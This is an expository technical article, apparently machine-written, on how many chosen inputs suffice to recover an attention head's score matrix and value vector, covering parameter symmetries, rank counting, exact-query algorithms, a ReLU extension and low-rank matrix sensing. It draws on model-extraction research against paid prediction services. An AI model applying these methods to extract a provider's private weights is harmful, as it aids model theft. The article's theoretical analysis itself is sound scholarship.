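# What a Transformer's behaviour reveals about its attention parameters, and how low rank reduces the queries needed

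## Attention layers, their parameters and what queries can show

Attention is the operation a Transformer uses to combine information from different places in a text. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation, without the recurrent and convolutional layers that earlier systems relied on. Like any neural network, a Transformer is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. Companies often sell access to a Transformer but keep its weights private, so customers see only the inputs they send and the outputs they get back.

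A customer who chooses the inputs well may still be able to work out some of the weights. Which weights can be recovered, and from how many inputs, is a mathematical question. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, gave what they believe to be the first proofs of this kind for attention. They were motivated partly by model theft and partly by the more basic question of which parts of a model are determined by its behaviour and which could be different without changing that behaviour.

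### From tokens to a single number

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector of d real numbers, where d is the width of the model. A text of N tokens becomes a matrix X with N rows, x₁ to x_N.

An attention head, the basic unit of an attention layer, multiplies each vector by three matrices of weights: the query projection Q, the key projection K and the value projection V. Each has r rows and d columns, so Qx, Kx and Vx have r coordinates apiece. The number r is the head dimension. The head compares the query vector of one token with the key vectors of all the tokens, and a closer match puts more of the matching token's value vector into the result. Seen from the last token, x_N, the score of token i is the dot product

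(Kxᵢ)ᵀ(Qx_N) = xᵢᵀKᵀQx_N.

The softmax function then converts the scores s₁, ..., s_N into positive weights that add up to one:

softmax(s)ᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + ... + exp(s_N)).

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score, for example, multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same factor, so the weights don't change. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors.

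Vaswani and colleagues also divide every score by √r, because vectors with many entries tend to have large dot products, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training makes little progress. Since the divisor is a constant, Kim and Kim (2026) absorb it into the weights in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, and nothing below depends on it.

Real attention layers run several heads side by side, each with its own projections, and mix their outputs with one more matrix. The original Transformer had width 512 and eight heads of dimension 64. The theorems about queries start from something smaller: a single head, read only at the last token, with one number as its output. To get that number, a read-out vector w_o with r coordinates multiplies the head's output. Bhattamishra and colleagues write the resulting function as

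f(X) = softmax(x₁ᵀWx_N, ..., x_NᵀWx_N)ᵀ(Xv), where W = KᵀQ and v = Vᵀw_o.

The d × d score matrix W determines how strongly each token attends to each other token. The value vector v has d coordinates and maps token i to the scalar xᵢᵀv. So f(X) is a weighted average of these N scalars, with W determining the weights.

For example, with d = 2, let W = [1 5; 0 1], the matrix with rows (1, 5) and (0, 1), let v = (3, 1), and let the input tokens be x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1). The last token is x₂, and Wx₂ = (5, 1), so the two scores are 5 and 1. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.982 and 0.018. The tokens' contributions are 3 and 1, so the output is 0.982 × 3 + 0.018 × 1, or about 2.96.

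This head lacks most of what surrounds attention in a working model. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers in each half of their network, followed each attention step with a feed-forward network (an ordinary network that processes every position separately), and added position information to the token vectors. Without position information, the head cannot register word order except for which token comes last, so shuffling the other tokens leaves f(X) unchanged. These omissions affect how far the theorems apply. According to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), nobody yet knows in general whether behaviour determines the parameters of deep networks with non-linear attention.

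### What no query can separate

Q and K enter the formula only through their product, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Take any invertible matrix A with r rows and r columns. Replace Q by AQ and K by A⁻ᵀK, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new score matrix is

(A⁻ᵀK)ᵀ(AQ) = KᵀA⁻¹AQ = KᵀQ = W.

Every score and every output stays the same for inputs of any length, so no choice of inputs can distinguish the two heads.

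The hand-sized example shows how thorough the disguise is. One way to get W = [1 5; 0 1] is

Q = [1 2; 0 1] and K = [1 0; 3 1].

Now choose A = [2 1; 1 1], whose inverse transpose is [1 −1; −1 2]. The replacements are

AQ = [2 5; 1 3] and A⁻ᵀK = [−2 −1; 5 2].

All eight entries have changed, and some have changed sign, but the transpose of the new K times the new Q is still [1 5; 0 1]. For the input above, both heads return 2.96. We therefore can't determine values such as the top-left entry of a head's query projection from the head's behaviour.

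A symmetry is a change of parameters that leaves the function unchanged for every input. The value side has one too, since the output depends on V and w_o only through v = Vᵀw_o. V and w_o together contain rd + r numbers, while v has only d. Kim and Kim therefore try to recover only W and v, and state explicitly that scalar outputs do not identify the factors of W and v.

People who compare or merge separately trained networks encounter the same symmetries, because two networks whose parameters look unrelated may compute nearly the same function. To handle this, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes each head by two products. The query-key product determines the scores, and the value-output product determines what the head passes on. For layers with several heads and full vector outputs, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that, outside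 a negligible set of parameters, two layers compute the same function only if they differ by the invertible changes inside each head and a reordering of the heads. The exceptions include layers where heads share a score matrix and so behave as one merged head.

Softmax does not hide any part of W, even though it ignores any constant added to all the scores. Changing W to W + D shifts the score of token i by xᵢᵀDx_N, and softmax cancels this shift only if it is the same for every possible xᵢ. The shift is zero when xᵢ is the zero vector, so it must be zero for every xᵢ. Dx_N must then be zero for every x_N, so D = 0. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that both W and v can be recovered for a single head whenever v is not zero. If v is zero, the head outputs zero whatever W is, so W cannot be recovered.

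### Rank and the number of unknowns

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Every column of W = KᵀQ is a linear combination of the r columns of Kᵀ, so the rank of W is at most r. When r is much smaller than d, W has far fewer free parameters than entries.

Counting them takes two steps. Q and K have rd entries each, 2rd in all. From this one has to subtract the freedom to choose A, which has r² entries. The subtraction is exact when W has rank r and not less. Suppose that (Q, K) and (Q′, K′) both produce such a W. Then the rows of Q and the rows of Q′ span the same space, so Q′ = AQ for exactly one invertible A, and K′ has to be A⁻ᵀK. Each W thus corresponds to a family of pairs with r² dimensions, and the number of independent real numbers in W is

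2rd − r² = r(2d − r).

This is the identifiable dimension of the score matrix. Counting the free parameters of W directly, without Q and K, gives the same result. The r independent columns can be chosen freely, which takes rd numbers, and each of the other d − r columns is a combination of them, which takes r numbers. The total is rd + r(d − r) = r(2d − r). In the example with r = d = 2, this is four, the number of entries in W. The value vector adds d unknowns to the head's total.

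The difference is large for realistic sizes. The smallest sizes below are those of the original Transformer, and Bhattamishra and colleagues cite the others as typical of modern models.

| Width d | Head dimension r | Entries of W: d² | Entries of Q and K: 2rd | Identifiable dimension: r(2d − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | 262,144 | 65,536 | 61,440 |
| 4,096 | 128 | 16,777,216 | 1,048,576 | 1,032,192 |
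| 8,192 | 128 | 67,108,864 | 2,097,152 | 2,080,768 |

At width 4,096 the score matrix has about sixteen times as many entries as independent numbers, and at width 8,192 about thirty-two times as many. Low rank accounts for nearly all of this reduction. The symmetry removes only r² numbers, which at width 4,096 is under two per cent of the entries of Q and K.

Each exact numerical answer gives one equation in the unknowns, so r(2d − r) + d is a natural but rough guide to the number of answers a learner needs. Some equations may be redundant, and even a complete set may be too hard to solve.

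### Kinds of query and kinds of success

In learning theory, a query is an input that a learner chooses and submits to an unknown function. A value query returns the function's real-valued output, here f(X), and a membership query returns only whether that output is positive. For the two-token input above, a value query returns 2.96 and a membership query returns "yes". These uses of "query" and "value" are unrelated to the matrices Q and V.

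A membership query reveals only the sign of the output. Multiplying v by any positive number scales every output by that factor but changes no signs, so membership queries can reveal the direction of v but not its length. Bhattamishra and colleagues point this out, and assume that v has length one when they work with such queries.

With both kinds of access, the learner may submit any real vectors, including ones that correspond to no word, whereas a public chatbot accepts only text. The learner also chooses its queries, unlike in the larger literature on learning attention from random examples. Query complexity is the number of queries an algorithm needs. It does not include computing time, which analysts bound separately.

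What counts as success varies as well. A literal copy, with every weight identical, is out of reach for the reasons just given. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call that goal a strawman, since many classes of network have symmetries of their own. Three realistic aims remain:

- Parameter recovery means finding the weights themselves, up to symmetry. For one head this means finding W and v.
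- An equivalent function is any model, whatever its weights, that gives the same output on every possible input.
- An approximate copy is a model that agrees with the original closely, or on most of the inputs that matter to the person copying it.

For a single head with v ≠ 0, recovering the parameters and finding an equivalent function are the same task, because multiplying out the projections of any equivalent head gives the same W and v. In larger networks, whose symmetries may not all be known, finding an equivalent function can be the more sensible goal.

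Making an approximate copy, by training a second model on the answers of the first, is a looser goal and usually an easier one. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish copies that reproduce the original's mistakes from copies that only do the original's task well. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) defines two models f and g as (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for all but a fraction δ of the inputs. When ε and δ are both zero, the models compute the same function except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero. Equivalence at larger values gives little information about the weights.

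Even when a function determines its parameters, there may be no practical way to find them. For example, a function might return 1 for a single secret password and 0 for everything else. The complete table of its outputs determines the password, but someone who can only submit guesses may have to try nearly every possible password. Jagielski and colleagues construct small neural networks that behave this way, with two layers and 3k units per layer, which output zero except on a very small part of their input space. If each input coordinate can take p values, extraction takes on the order of pᵏ queries. With the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image pixel and k = 10, that is more than 10²⁴.

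Bhattamishra and colleagues call a class of functions identifiable if some set of inputs and outputs determines which function it is, and efficiently learnable if an algorithm can learn the function with a number of queries and a running time that grow only polynomially with quantities such as d. A proof of identifiability need not provide a learning algorithm. Kim and Kim have one result of each kind for layers with several heads. Their identifiability proof needs only three-token inputs, while their algorithm uses longer ones.

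### The older question for feed-forward networks

Both sides of that distinction were studied before the Transformer. In 1993 Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, showed that complete knowledge of the output of a feed-forward network built on the tanh function fixes the number of layers, their sizes and all the weights, up to reordering the units and flipping signs. The result requires generic conditions, which rule out cases such as two units with identical incoming weights, where only the sum of the outgoing weights is visible. The proof extends the output to complex numbers and recovers the network from the points where it diverges, so it assumes the whole function is known and gives no number of queries. Practical attacks came with paid prediction services. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*,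 observed that a logistic regression on d features returns a sigmoid of a linear expression, so inverting the sigmoid turns d + 1 answers into d + 1 linear equations for its d + 1 unknowns. Their test models took 41 queries on average. A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries for a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9 per cent of tested inputs, and attacks given only class labels needed up to a hundred times as many queries as equation-solving. Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked networks built on ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such networks are linear in pieces, and the kinks between the pieces expose the weights. They extracted a network of about 100,000 parameters with roughly three million queries in under an hour, given a known architecture, arbitrary inputs and 64-bit outputs. Later attacks relaxed some of these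 conditions, as the title of *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) indicates. But the 2020 attack depends on the kinks, and its inventors wrote that it would fail on any activation function without linear pieces, which softmax also lacks.

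## One attention head with exact outputs

Suppose a learner can submit any list of real vectors X to a single attention head of width d and receive the exact value of f(X). Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that d + d² value queries are then enough to recover W and v, as long as v is not the zero vector. Their proof is a short algorithm that finds v with d one-token inputs, then W with d² two-token inputs.

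The algorithm uses d² + d queries, one for each entry of W and v, which is 262,656 at width 512. No shorter list of inputs fixed in advance can distinguish all heads of width d, because the outputs vary continuously with W and v, and a continuous map from d² + d dimensions into fewer dimensions always maps some two different points to the same point. A learner needs to know something about W beforehand to use fewer queries, for example that its rank is low.

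### One token gives v

If the input is a single token x, softmax has only one score to convert, and the single weight has to be 1. The score no longer matters, and the output is

f(x) = xᵀv.

Let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Submitting eᵢ returns vᵢ, so d queries return all of v.

### Two tokens give one equation in W

For an input of N tokens, the output is a weighted average with N − 1 independent unknown weights, because the weights add up to one. A single number can't determine them all unless N is two.

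Write w_j for column j of W, which equals We_j. To learn about this column, the learner picks a vector u, called a probe, and submits the two tokens

x₁ = u + e_j and x₂ = e_j.

Because e_j is the last token, both scores depend on W only through column j:

s₁ = (u + e_j)ᵀw_j and s₂ = e_jᵀw_j, so s₁ − s₂ = uᵀw_j.

Softmax depends only on this difference. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(s₁) gives the weight of the first token:

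exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−uᵀw_j)) = σ(uᵀw_j).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which rises steadily from 0 to 1. The two tokens contribute uᵀv + v_j and v_j, so the head returns

y = v_j + σ(uᵀw_j) × uᵀv.

The learner chose u and already has v, which leaves the sigmoid as the only unknown. Solving for it gives the attention weight p = (y − v_j)/(uᵀv), and inverting the sigmoid gives

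uᵀw_j = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This is a linear equation in the d entries of w_j, so the learner can solve for the column with d linearly independent probes. Recovering all d columns takes d² queries. Because the same probes work for every column, the learner has to invert only one d × d matrix.

The division by uᵀv requires uᵀv ≠ 0, and a different derivation would not remove this condition. If uᵀv = 0, both tokens contribute the same number v_j, so their average is v_j whatever the weights are, and the answer contains no information about W.

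When v ≠ 0, probes drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution satisfy the condition and are linearly independent with probability one. Bhattamishra and colleagues also give a deterministic choice, which uses a position p where v_p ≠ 0. For each position ℓ with v_ℓ ≠ 0, the probe e_ℓ returns W_ℓj. For each position ℓ with v_ℓ = 0, the probe e_ℓ + e_p returns W_ℓj + W_pj, and the learner subtracts the known W_pj.

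When v = 0, the head always outputs zero, so every probe fails. A tiny non-zero v causes no difficulty when the outputs are exact, but it matters a great deal when they are noisy.

### The algorithm on a head of width two

Let v = (1, 2) and W = [0.5 −1; 0 2]. The head returns 1 and 2, the two entries of v, on the one-token inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both are nonzero, so e₁ and e₂ can serve as the probes. Four more queries give the following answers.

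| Probe u | Column j | Tokens x₁ and x₂ | Output y | Attention weight p | Recovered entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) and (1, 0) | 1.6225 | 0.6225 | W₁₁ = 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | W₂₁ = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 2.2689 | 0.2689 | W₁₂ = −1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 2) and (0, 1) | 3.7616 | 0.8808 | W₂₂ = 2 |

Subtracting v₂ = 2 from the output leaves 1.7616, and dividing that by uᵀv = 2 gives an attention weight of 0.8808. The last entry is therefore ln(0.8808/0.1192) = 2. The outputs 2 and 2.2689 come from inputs with the same first token, (1, 1), but they lead to different columns of W because the inputs' last tokens differ.

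If v were (1, 0) instead, the probe (0, 1) would be useless, because the tokens (1, 1) and (1, 0) would both contribute 1 and the head would return 1 for any W. The learner would use the probe (1, 1) in its place.

### Adding a ReLU layer

In a Transformer, attention passes a vector on to a feed-forward network. Bhattamishra and colleagues extend their method to a Transformer with one head, followed by a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units and no biases (a bias is a constant that a unit adds before applying ReLU). Write z(X) for the average of the token vectors, weighted by attention. The model computes

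T(X) = w_oᵀ ReLU(Aᵀz(X)).

Each column of the d × m matrix A belongs to one hidden unit and already includes the effect of the value projection. The vector w_o now has m coordinates, one output weight per unit.

ReLU stands between the learner and the attention weights, but two queries remove it. The learner submits X and then −X, the same input with every token negated. The scores do not change, because

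(−xᵢ)ᵀW(−x_N) = xᵢᵀWx_N.

The attention weights therefore stay the same, while the average changes sign: z(−X) = −z(X). For any number t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. Applying this to every hidden unit gives

T(X) − T(−X) = w_oᵀAᵀz(X) = z(X)ᵀv, where v = Aw_o.

The right-hand side is the output of a plain attention head with score matrix W and value vector Aw_o. Two queries to the Transformer therefore simulate one query to that head, so 2(d + d²) queries recover W and Aw_o if Aw_o ≠ 0. The learner doesn't need to know anything else about the feed-forward network, not even how many hidden units it has.

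We can see the cancellation by adding two hidden units to the head from the worked example. Their weight vectors are (1, 1) and (0, −1) and their output weights are 1 and −1, so Aw_o = (1, 2) as before. For the tokens (0, 2) and (0, 1), the attention average is (0, 1.8808). The inputs to the hidden units are 1.8808 and −1.8808, so only the unit with output weight 1 is active and the Transformer returns 1.8808. For the negated tokens, only the other unit is active and the Transformer returns −1.8808. The difference between the two outputs is 3.7616, the output in the table.

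Biases break this cancellation, since ReLU(t + b) − ReLU(−t + b) generally differs from t; they come up again with several heads.

The subtraction also fails when Aw_o = 0, because T(X) − T(−X) is then zero for every X. This is a weaker failure than v = 0 in a plain head. For example, take hidden units with weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and output weights of 1. Then Aw_o = 0 and T(X) = |z₁(X)|, where z₁ is the first coordinate of z. With the same W as before, the output is 1.6225 both for the tokens (2, 0) and (1, 0) and for their negatives. The difference is zero, but either output alone is enough to find W₁₁ = 0.5. We could recover all of W from the unsubtracted outputs by using two-token inputs with the probes (1, 0) and (1, 1). Bhattamishra and colleagues accordingly claim only that queries of the subtracted kind can't identify W when Aw_o = 0.

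### What remains to be learned about the feed-forward layer

The subtraction recovers W but leaves A and w_o unknown, apart from their product. When the input is a single token, z(X) is that token, so T(x) = w_oᵀReLU(Aᵀx) and the output depends only on the feed-forward network. Bhattamishra and colleagues assume that some algorithm can use value queries to find a network that computes the same function. If this algorithm needs q queries, recovering the whole Transformer takes q + 2(d + d²) queries. Their theorem thus reduces learning the Transformer to learning its feed-forward network, and it applies only to networks that the assumed algorithm can learn.

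*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives such an algorithm for bias-free networks of exactly this form, provided the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent. The algorithm searches along a random line for places where the function's slope changes, which happens when a hidden unit switches on or off. The change in slope equals that unit's weight vector times its output weight, up to sign. The algorithm then solves 2m linear equations to find the signs. A version that uses only value queries succeeds with probability 1 − δ after on the order of dm log(m/δ) of them. Linear independence allows at most d hidden units, so the original Transformer's feed-forward layers would not qualify, as they had 2,048 hidden units for a width of 512.

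Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, removed the limit on the number of units. For a network with one hidden layer, they need only a general-position condition, which excludes a set of weights with probability zero. They don't need to find each unit's sign, because of the identity used in the subtraction above, ReLU(−t) = ReLU(t) − t. A unit recovered with the wrong sign therefore differs from the true one only by a linear function, and a single extra term can correct all of these errors.

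But their algorithm is for networks with biases. It relies on kinks along the coordinate axes being some distance from the origin and from one another, whereas in a bias-free network every kink passes through the origin. Bhattamishra and colleagues conjecture that a modified version would work.

Kim and Kim need no separate learning algorithm and allow more than d hidden units, but they impose other conditions. For a single head, their theorem requires Aw_o ≠ 0, a known number m of hidden units, non-zero weights for every unit, and no two weight vectors that are multiples of each other. Removing the linear part of the feed-forward function leaves a weighted sum of absolute values, whose slope depends on which side of each kink the input lies. The theorem also requires all 2ᵐ combinations of sides to give different slopes. Under these conditions, their algorithm returns an equivalent Transformer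 with at most 2m + 2 hidden units after finitely many queries. The theorem sets no limit on the number of queries, so it does not establish efficient learning.

### Why random examples are harder

The algorithm for a single head depends on inputs that almost never occur by chance. Suppose instead that every example has k tokens and that each coordinate of each token is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An example isolates v if all its tokens are identical, because the attention weights then make no difference. This happens with probability 2 to the power −d(k − 1), or about one in a million for d = 20 and k = 2. A typical answer combines v with k − 1 unknown attention weights, so even a learner who knew v would have only one number from which to determine them all.

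Chen and Li (2024), in *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer*, analysed this distribution and gave what they describe as the first guarantee of its type for softmax attention, even with a single head. They aim for probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which means that, with high probability, the learner's predictions have a small average error on new random inputs. Their learner receives the full output vector at every position, which is far more than one number per example, and they still need several non-degeneracy conditions on the weights. With H heads, their algorithm runs in time (dk) to the power O(H³), which is polynomial for one head. Even for one head, they say it is unclear how general the conditions for efficient learning can be.

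Chen and Li also explain why the standard techniques for feed-forward networks do not carry over to attention. Many of those techniques estimate correlations between the output and polynomials of the input. These correlations have a usable form for a network with one hidden layer, because its output is a sum of separate units. Softmax mixes the tokens non-linearly, and nobody has found a comparable form for attention. Other techniques rely on the network having few hidden units, so that its output depends on only a few directions in the input, but a head whose score matrix has high rank depends on all directions. Their own algorithm is geometric and uses the examples to shrink a convex region that contains the unknown parameters.

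With many heads, learning can be hard even from two-token inputs if the learner doesn't choose them. Chen and Li prove this for statistical query algorithms, which work with averages over random examples instead of individual ones. With H heads, such an algorithm needs either d to the power Ω(H) averages or averages accurate to within d to the power −Ω(H). This exponential growth in H implies little about a single head, and the layers used in the proof violate the conditions of Chen and Li's algorithm.

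*Minimax Rates for Learning Pairwise Interactions in Attention-Style Models* (Zucker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from random examples rather than exact recovery. It shows that the best possible worst-case error in a single-layer model falls as M to the power −2β/(2β + 1), where M is the number of samples and β measures how smooth the activation function is. For β = 1, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many samples. The rate does not depend on the width once M is large enough relative to rd. The error stays above zero at any finite M, whereas d + d² exact value queries reduce it to zero.

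Barnfield et al. (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, study a classifier that must find a hidden signal in a few informative tokens. Two gradient updates are enough to partly align its query weights with the signal. This helps explain training, but partial alignment tells us far less than the exact weights would.

### Why a ReLU network is harder to recover from queries

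A feed-forward network with one hidden ReLU layer looks no more complicated than an attention head, since each has one matrix, one vector and one kind of non-linearity. In *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) gave the first polynomial-time query algorithm for arbitrary networks of this type. Earlier lower bounds suggest that no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same from random examples, so queries evidently help here too. But their algorithm finds only an approximation, with a small average squared error over Gaussian inputs, and they point out that no bounded number of queries can recover the exact weights without assumptions about how well separated the weight vectors are.

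They illustrate the difficulty with a network that has one input and three hidden units:

F(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ).

This function is zero everywhere except between a and a + δ, where it has a small bump. A binary search for the kinks fails because the function is flat at both ends of the search interval and usually in the middle, so the learner can't tell which half to keep. It has to try points until one lands on the bump. If a could be anywhere between 0 and 1, that takes on the order of 1/δ queries, or about a million for δ = 10⁻⁶. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by tolerating some error. They show that kinks come very close together only when several units are nearly alike, and that a much smaller network can then replace those units with little loss of accuracy.

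A single attention head has no flat regions like those of a ReLU network. The sigmoid increases everywhere, so any change in uᵀw_j changes the answer to a two-token query, provided uᵀv ≠ 0. The learner can therefore choose its probes in advance, without searching for places where the function is informative. The answer also contains just one sigmoid, while a ReLU network returns only the sum of m hidden units. Finally, the answer to a one-token query doesn't depend on W, so the learner can find v first. A ReLU network has no comparable input that isolates its output weights from its hidden weights.

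This makes the single head unusual even among simple functions. Bhattamishra (2026) notes in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* that a polynomial number of queries is not enough to learn conjunctions, which are true only when every condition on a list holds. A conjunction that fixes all d true-or-false inputs is like the secret password described earlier, with 2ᵈ possibilities to try.

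The bump also matters for the Transformer with a ReLU layer, since it does not depend on biases. With two inputs, the bias-free network

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − ax₂) + ReLU(x₁ − (a + δ)x₂) − ReLU(2x₁ − (2a + δ)x₂)

is zero unless x₁/x₂ lies between a and a + δ. Its weight vectors, multiplied by their output weights 1, 1 and −1, add up to zero, so Aw_o = 0. If B is the feed-forward layer, the subtracted queries always return zero. The unsubtracted queries also return zero unless the attention average happens to fall inside the narrow wedge where B is active, which again takes on the order of 1/δ attempts.

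Chen and colleagues constructed the one-input bump as a worst-case example, and trained networks appear to be easier. They note that on networks that arise in practice, a refinement of binary search by Carlini, Jagielski and others can find a kink in a constant number of steps.

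## One low-rank head: why fewer queries are enough

The single-head algorithm uses d² two-token queries to learn W because it treats every entry as a separate unknown. But when the head dimension r is smaller than the width d, W has only r(2d − r) independent unknowns. A learner that made full use of the low rank would need (d − r)² fewer queries, since d² − r(2d − r) = (d − r)². At width 4,096 and head dimension 128, it would need about a sixteenth as many queries as the single-head algorithm.

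Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that if the learner knows an upper bound r on the rank of W, the number of queries can grow like rd instead of d². The model is still one head with exact outputs, and the learner may still submit any real vectors. If v ≠ 0, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers W and v exactly from d + m value queries, where m is a constant multiple of rd. The probability that it fails shrinks exponentially as m grows.

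### One query, one combination of entries

Low rank doesn't help with v, which still takes d one-token queries. To learn about W, the learner picks two vectors a and b and submits the tokens

x₁ = a + b and x₂ = b.

In the earlier algorithm b was always a basis vector e_j, so each answer concerned a single column of W. With a general b the two scores differ by aᵀWb, and the head returns

y = bᵀv + σ(aᵀWb) × aᵀv.

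As before, the learner solves for the attention weight and inverts the sigmoid, which gives aᵀWb whenever aᵀv ≠ 0.

The head of width two from the previous section has v = (1, 2) and W = [0.5 −1; 0 2]. With a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1), the tokens are (2, 0) and (1, −1), and the head returns 0.1326. Since bᵀv = −1 and aᵀv = 3, the attention weight is 1.1326/3 = 0.3775, so aᵀWb = −0.5. This equals W₁₁ + W₂₁ − W₁₂ − W₂₂, a combination of all four entries of W.

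The product aᵀWb is the sum of aᵢb_jW_ij over all i and j. It is called a rank-one measurement because the coefficients aᵢb_j form the matrix abᵀ, which has rank one. A two-token query can return only rank-one measurements, because the scores of any two tokens x₁ and x₂ differ by (x₁ − x₂)ᵀWx₂.

Recovering an unknown matrix from linear combinations of its entries is a well-studied problem called matrix sensing. The softmax no longer appears in the recovery problem, and the only non-linearity left is the limit on the rank.

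With Gaussian a and b, every answer depends on every entry of W. If the learner used only basis vectors, each answer would be a single entry, and a random sample of entries can miss nearly all the information in W. *ROP* (Cai and Zhang, 2015) gives the example of a matrix with only one non-zero row. It has rank one, but the learner can't recover it from individual entries without seeing that whole row. At width 4,096, a random sixteenth of all entries would include only about 256 of the 4,096 in that row.

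### Minimising the nuclear norm

With fewer than d² measurements, infinitely many matrices fit all the answers, and the learner looks for one of low rank. Minimising the rank directly is intractable in general (Eldar, Needell and Plan, 2011, *Unicity conditions for low-rank matrix recovery*), so learners usually minimise the nuclear norm instead.

A matrix maps the unit sphere to a possibly flattened ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. Minimising the nuclear norm favours low rank because removing a small singular value, such as 0.01, lowers the norm by the full 0.01. The same removal lowers the sum of squares by only 0.0001, so minimising squares would tend to leave many small values in place. The nuclear norm is also convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum,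 and standard software for semidefinite programs can minimise it.

For example, suppose a learner knows three entries of the matrix [1 1; 1 x]. The rank is one only if x = 1. The nuclear norm is √((x − 1)² + 4) for x up to 1 and x + 1 for larger x, so minimizing it gives the right answer, x = 1. Minimizing the sum of squared entries instead gives x = 0, which makes the rank two.

But the same method fails on [1 2; 2 x]. If the matrix is known to have rank one, the other three entries determine that x = 4, which gives a nuclear norm of 5. At x = 1 the singular values are 3 and 1, so the nuclear norm is 4, and nuclear-norm minimisation returns a rank-two matrix instead.

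Cai and Zhang prove that, with high probability, 2Crd Gaussian rank-one measurements are enough for the method to recover every d × d matrix of rank at most r, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on d or r. Bhattamishra and colleagues obtain their result by applying this theorem to the answers from two-token queries.

The proof relies on a condition that Cai and Zhang call restricted uniform boundedness. It requires that, for every matrix M of rank at most kr, the average of |aᵀMb| over the learner's measurements lies between C₁‖M‖ and C₂‖M‖. Here k is a whole number, at least 2, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Two different matrices of rank r differ by a matrix of rank at most 2r, so the lower limit ensures that at least one measurement gives different results for them. If C₂/C₁ is also below √k, nuclear-norm minimisation finds the right matrix.

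Earlier work on matrix sensing used squares instead of absolute values, which for rank-one measurements would have lost the reduction in queries. Let M be the first coefficient matrix a₁b₁ᵀ, scaled so that ‖M‖ = 1. The first measurement of M is then the product of the lengths of a₁ and b₁, or about d. It adds about d²/m to the average of the squares, and this term stays bounded only if m is at least of order d². It adds only about d/m to the average of the absolute values, and this term stays bounded once m exceeds d.

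### How large is the constant?

The theorem requires fewer than d² queries only if 2Crd < d², which means C < d/(2r). Neither paper computes C, but it would have to be below 16 at width 4,096 and head dimension 128, and below 4 for the original Transformer, which has width 512 and head dimension 64.

The proof gives some idea of how large C is. Cai and Zhang establish their condition for C₁ below 1/3 and C₂ above 1, so C₂/C₁ exceeds 3 and k must be at least 10. The condition then has to hold for all matrices of rank up to 10r. These include every matrix whose non-zero entries lie in one particular set of 10r rows, and such matrices form a linear space of dimension 10rd. With fewer than 10rd linear measurements, some non-zero matrix in that space gives zero on all of them, so this proof can't give a C below 5. For the original Transformer, 10r is 640, which is more than the width, so the condition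 would have to hold for every matrix. That takes d² measurements, so the theorem as proved doesn't reduce the number of queries.

Results are better in simulations. Cai and Zhang found that slightly fewer than 5rd = 2,500 measurements were enough for 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5. That is about a quarter of the 10,000 entries and 2.6 times the 975 independent unknowns, and it corresponds to a C just under 2.5. If the same ratio held for larger matrices, about 2.6 million queries would be enough at width 4,096, roughly a sixth of d². The original Transformer would need about 164,000 instead of 262,144. Both estimates extrapolate from matrices with at most 100 rows. The computation also becomes demanding as d grows, because the semidefinite program uses a 2d × 2d matrix and has one constraint per measurement.

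### Rebuilding W from columns and rows

Division solves the example where the nuclear norm failed. If [1 2; 2 x] has rank one, its rows are proportional, so x = 2 × 2/1 = 4. The same idea works for a d × d matrix of any rank r and needs exactly r(2d − r) measurements.

Gesmundo, Grosdos and Uschmajew (2025), in *Identifiability through special linear measurements*, state the general rule, which numerical analysts call cross approximation. If a matrix has rank r, and the r × r block where r chosen rows and r chosen columns cross is invertible, then the matrix equals the chosen columns, times the inverse of the block, times the chosen rows. The generalised Nyström method, which *Fast and stable randomized low-rank matrix approximation* (2020) develops, replaces individual rows and columns with linear combinations of them. The derivation below applies this method to an attention head. Bhattamishra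 and colleagues use a nuclear-norm method instead, so the query count comes from this derivation and not from their theorem.

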